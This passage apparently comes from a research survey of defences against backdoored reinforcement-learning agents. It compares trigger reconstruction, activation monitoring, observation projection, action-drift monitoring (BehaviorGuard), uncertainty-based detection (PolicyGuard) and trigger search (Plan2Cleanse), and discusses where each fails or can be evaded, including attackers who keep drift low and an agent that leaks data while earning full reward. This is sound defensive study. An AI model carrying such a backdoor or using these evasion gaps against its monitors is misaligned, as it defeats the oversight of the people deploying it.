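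BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) make retraining more targeted. They reconstruct the trigger, then fine-tune the agent to stop responding to it. This can work very well when the reconstruction is accurate, but it takes hours and requires access to the model's parameters.

### Watching the agent's neurons

A defender who can see inside the network can also monitor it during use instead of changing it. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested this on a version of Ashcraft and Karra's lava grid, again with an arrangement of lava squares as the trigger.

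One detector used the activations of 64 neurons, recorded over 10,000 episodes without the trigger. It counted how many neurons left their usual range and flagged an episode if the count was too high. The best version detected 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones.

This was an encouraging early result, but it came from one backdoored agent in one small environment. Vyas and colleagues tried nine definitions of the usual range and 80 cut-offs for the count, and the headline figures come from the best combination. A defender who has never seen the trigger could not choose the settings that way and would probably do somewhat worse.

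### Cleaning what the agent sees

Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a defender could remove the trigger from the observation before the agent sees it. The defender collects clean observations and finds the directions in which they vary, using the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. These directions span a "safe subspace". If they form the columns of a matrix $U$, the agent receives

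$$\hat s = UU^\top s$$

instead of the observation $s$. Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness in clean images. If a trigger raises one of them from 0.4 to 1.0, the projection replaces the pair (1.0, 0.4) with (0.7, 0.7). The mismatch has gone, although the brightness is still wrong.

Vyas and colleagues explain that the method guarantees the agent's performance against triggers outside the safe subspace. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the attacker's trigger that the defender cannot check. Researchers have since bypassed projection and other defences that rely on the trigger's appearance.

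It is unclear how well projection works, even against simple triggers. In *BehaviorGuard*, it cut the normal score in Breakout from 445 to 212, and the triggered score was 221. In *Plan2Cleanse*, which measures scores on a different scale, the agent kept 94% of its normal score in the same game, with or without the trigger. The *Plan2Cleanse* result is a little doubtful because the paper's table gives identical averages and standard deviations with and without the trigger in two games, for both projection and BIRD. The table may report one set of measurements twice.

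Estimates of how long projection takes also differ. Vyas and colleagues found that it took several days, longer than training the agent. *BehaviorGuard* reports that preparing it took just under an hour, but running 1,000 episodes then took 77 minutes instead of 14.

*Recover Triggered States* replaces the observation only when it looks wrong. The defender trains a model $T$ to predict the next observation from the previous one and the agent's action. During use, the agent acts on the prediction if

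$$\lVert T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) - s_t\rVert_2 > h$$

where $h$ is a chosen threshold. Small errors in a prediction can still lead the agent to a very different action, so Chen and colleagues also trained the model to produce observations on which the agent acts as it would on the real ones.

A trigger lasting one step reduced the agents to 58% of their normal performance, and one lasting two steps reduced them to 5%. With the defence, they performed at 102% and 95% of normal. With a model trained only to predict observations, they performed at 87% after one step but 15% after two, because the second prediction builds on the errors in the first. Longer triggers would compound these errors.

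This approach is suited to defending against sensor tampering. If the attacker instead puts a real object in front of a car, the car may need to react to it. A model that fails to predict a child running into the road could also replace the child with an empty street.

### Watching for unusual actions

BehaviorGuard, published in May 2026, monitors the probabilities that an agent gives to its actions. It doesn't try to identify the trigger. From clean runs, the defender calculates the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$. If the agent gives that action probability $p_{t,k}$ at step $t$, the drift score is

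$$D_t = \tfrac12\sum_k\Big(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\Big)^2$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The defence counts a step as drifting if its score is above the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs. After five drifting steps in a row, it starts replacing the agent's actions, each with a probability of 50%. The replacement is the most common action at the same point in time in clean runs.

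The table shows average scores for the first three games and win rates in per cent for the rest. SHINE and BIRD are the two retraining methods described above.

| Game | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 404.0 | 570.9 | 517.8 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 1,630.8 | – | 1,656.1 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | – | 17.9 | 18.2 |
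| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| Sumo | 33.0 | 15.9 | 29.3 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Run to Goal, ants | 49.9 | 18.8 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 49.7 |
| Cooperative team (QMIX algorithm) | 99.1 | 21.9 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 |

BehaviorGuard restored nearly all the lost performance in every game and did little harm when the trigger was absent. SHINE did about as well against these attacks. When the attacker kept the poisoned rewards within the normal range, as Q-Incept does, BehaviorGuard had a clearer advantage. It recovered 109% of the lost performance on average, compared with 72% for SHINE and 64% for BIRD.

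Recoveries above 100% are puzzling. In Breakout, the defended agent scored 518 with the trigger and 465 without it. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap across 1,000 episodes. *BehaviorGuard* attributes such results to "regularization effects" but doesn't investigate them.

The defence can also flag a whole run as suspicious. By design, about 5% of clean runs exceed its threshold. With a stricter threshold and 1% false alarms, it still detected 88 to 92% of triggered runs in the three two-player games. The defence takes little computing time. Preparation took 19 minutes, and running 1,000 episodes took 16 minutes, compared with 14 minutes without a defence. BIRD took 1.3 hours in total, and SHINE took 6.75 hours.

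The main weakness is that $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are computed over all situations together. Suppose a car spends 2% of its steps at red lights, where it brakes with a probability close to 1, and almost never brakes elsewhere. Its braking probability then has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Correct braking at a red light gets a drift score of 49, while ordinary driving gets 0.02. Red lights account for fewer than 5% of steps, so the defence would treat braking as drift and might replace it with "drive on". Such mistakes don't seem to matter much in the games, since normal scores held up, but they would be dangerous on a road.

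BehaviorGuard would also react too late to a triggered action that does its damage in fewer than five steps. Its baseline may need recalibrating whenever the agent meets new opponents or conditions. *BehaviorGuard* leaves open how well the defence works against an attacker who deliberately keeps drift low. It also lists continuous actions as future work, although its two-player games already use them. It doesn't explain how a score based on the probabilities of separate actions applies to continuous ones.

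### Judging each step by its context

PolicyGuard, published in June 2026, evaluates an action together with the observation and history that led to it. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions are less certain for inputs further from its training data. The defender trains the model on clean episodes and treats high uncertainty as a sign of a backdoor.

The model first turns each step into a list of numbers and then measures its distance to a set of learned reference points. With a single reference point at distance $d$, and leaving out a correction term, the uncertainty would be

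$$U = 1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly familiarity fades. A step at distance $0.1\ell$ has an uncertainty of 0.01, and one at distance $\ell$ has 0.63. The model normally needs a complete episode, which isn't available while the agent is still acting. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of earlier episodes and averages the resulting scores, leaving out the extremes.

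*PolicyGuard* proves that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty than normal ones, assuming that triggered steps lie further from the reference points. Whether they do is most of what a defender would want to know, and the assumption may fail if the target action is ordinary in a similar situation.

The experiments measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal step. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows averages over three Atari games with TrojDRL backdoors and four two-player games with BACKDOORL backdoors. In the "separate program" tests, the backdoor was a second policy that ordinary code switched on when the trigger appeared.

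| Defence | Atari | Two-player games | Atari, separate program | Two-player, separate program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |

STRIP detected ordinary backdoors in Atari better than PolicyGuard did, but it needs the agent's action probabilities, whereas PolicyGuard needs only observations and actions. The results for a separate program matter to people who receive only an agent's actions from an online service because, unlike the customer in *BadNets*, they can't check what produces those actions.

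Against Q-Incept, PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of normal steps. That false alarm rate is high for continuous use. A car that makes ten decisions a second would have about one false alarm a second. If one step in 1,000 were triggered, 100,000 steps would produce about 75 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. The AUROC tests don't show this problem because half their samples came from backdoored behaviour.

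PolicyGuard tested an attacker who knew about the detector and chose less unusual actions. In two games, the backdoor took hold only at poisoning rates above 40%, where the agent played noticeably worse and the uncertainty rose. This evidence is useful but covers only one way of adapting the attack.

The defence raises an alarm but doesn't correct the action. It examined only the first four steps after each trigger, because the agents in these games usually needed at least seven bad steps to fail. That leaves time to intervene in Pong, but perhaps not for a driving agent at a junction. The defence's delay per step was about 9% shorter than SHINE's.

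### Searching for the trigger

Plan2Cleanse, also published in May 2026, can test an agent before anyone uses it. The defender runs the agent in a simulator and searches for inputs that make it fail. In a two-player game, the search looks for a sequence of opponent's moves $a_{1:T}$ that achieves

$$\max_{a_{1:T}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(-r_t)\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's reward. The minus sign means that the search looks for the lowest return. It builds a tree of possible moves, simulates what follows, and spends more time on branches where the agent does badly. In Atari games, it searches over positions for a patch in the image instead.

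The researchers ran the search from 500 random starting points, with up to 1,000 episodes each. The table shows how often, in per cent, the search found at least one working trigger. PolicyCleanse, an earlier defence from 2023, trains a separate agent to find triggers. The wireless tests simulate a phone network in which some backdoors respond to their triggers more reliably than others.

| Setting | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
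|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 58.6 | 59.5 | 94.6 |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 3.0 | 60.9 | 99.7 |
| Wireless, responds almost always | 1.3 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| Wireless, responds sometimes | 2.0 | 48.4 | 90.6 |
| Wireless, responds rarely | 1.5 | 12.1 | 73.5 |

The humanoid result is the strongest, because random moves almost never activated that backdoor. The ant result is weaker evidence, because random moves activated its backdoor more than half the time. The search found no triggers in agents without a backdoor. It needed 46 steps on average to find a trigger for the humanoid, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse.

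Once Plan2Cleanse has found triggers, it can protect the agent during use. If an opponent's move resembles part of a known trigger, Plan2Cleanse simulates several possible responses and chooses the one with the highest predicted return. In Pong, this raised the triggered score from 0.03 to 0.95, compared with a normal score of 1.00. In Breakout, the triggered score rose from 16.3 to 20.5, compared with a normal score of 22.9. Scores without the trigger did not change.

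Plan2Cleanse had mixed results in Run to Goal. The humanoid won 53.3% of triggered games with the defence and 34.7% without it. An agent with no backdoor won 47.0%, so some of the gain probably came from planning ahead rather than from countering the backdoor. The ant won less often with Plan2Cleanse (31.3%) than with PolicyCleanse (40.3%).

Planning takes a lot of computation. Each corrected action in Run to Goal required about 2,000 simulated steps, so a robot that made ten decisions a second would need 20,000 simulated steps per second while under attack. In the wireless task, each correction required only 50 simulated steps and took 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for that application.

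*Plan2Cleanse* acknowledges that its search can miss rare triggers, and the online protection covers only triggers similar to those the search has found. The search also needs a visible sign of failure. For example, a language-model agent that leaks data while completing its task would still earn its full reward. The defender can also score other bad outcomes, but has to think of them in advance.

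### What the defences take for granted

The defences need different kinds of access, so the best choice depends partly on what the user has.

| Defence | Clean data | Other requirements | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward range check | None | Known reward limits | Flags rewards during training |
| Fine-tuning | Clean data or environment | Access to parameters | Changes the model |
| Vyas and colleagues' detector | 10,000 episodes | Access to neurons | Flags episodes |
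| Projection | Clean observations | Trigger outside the safe subspace | Changes observations |
| *Recover Triggered States* | About 50,000 steps | Predictable environment | Replaces observations |
| BehaviorGuard | 1,000 episodes in the timing test | Action probabilities | Flags runs and replaces actions |
| PolicyGuard | 20,000 episodes | Observations and actions | Flags steps |
| Plan2Cleanse | None | Simulator with rewards | Finds triggers and replaces actions |

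The user can obtain clean data by recording the suspect agent itself in an environment that the attacker has not touched, as PolicyGuard does. It is less clear whether BehaviorGuard's clean runs come from the suspect agent or from a separate clean one. A user who has downloaded a single policy probably has no clean agent for comparison. But runs of the suspect agent would already contain any drift that is present without the trigger, so comparing against them couldn't reveal that drift.

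The requirement for clean data is harder to meet if the attacker supplied the simulator. Supposedly clean runs recorded there might contain triggered steps, which the defence would learn to treat as normal. Plan2Cleanse needs no clean data, but it has a similar problem. In a Daze simulator, obeying the trigger has no harmful consequences, so a search for low returns there would probably not flag the behaviour. The user would need an independent simulator.

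Published comparisons don't settle which defence is best either. SHINE performed well in *BehaviorGuard*, but *Plan2Cleanse* couldn't reproduce its published results, even after an email exchange with SHINE's first author.

The three 2026 studies mostly used backdoors that make an agent fail, repeat a target action or act at random. They did not test Daze or an agent that competently pursues another goal, such as the grid-world agent that walked to the attacker's corner. Such an agent might be harder to detect because most of its individual actions look normal. The studies also did not test driving agents, physical robots, vision-language-action models or tool-using language models. *PolicyGuard* notes that noisy sensors and changing conditions could make its uncertainty score less reliable outside a simulator.
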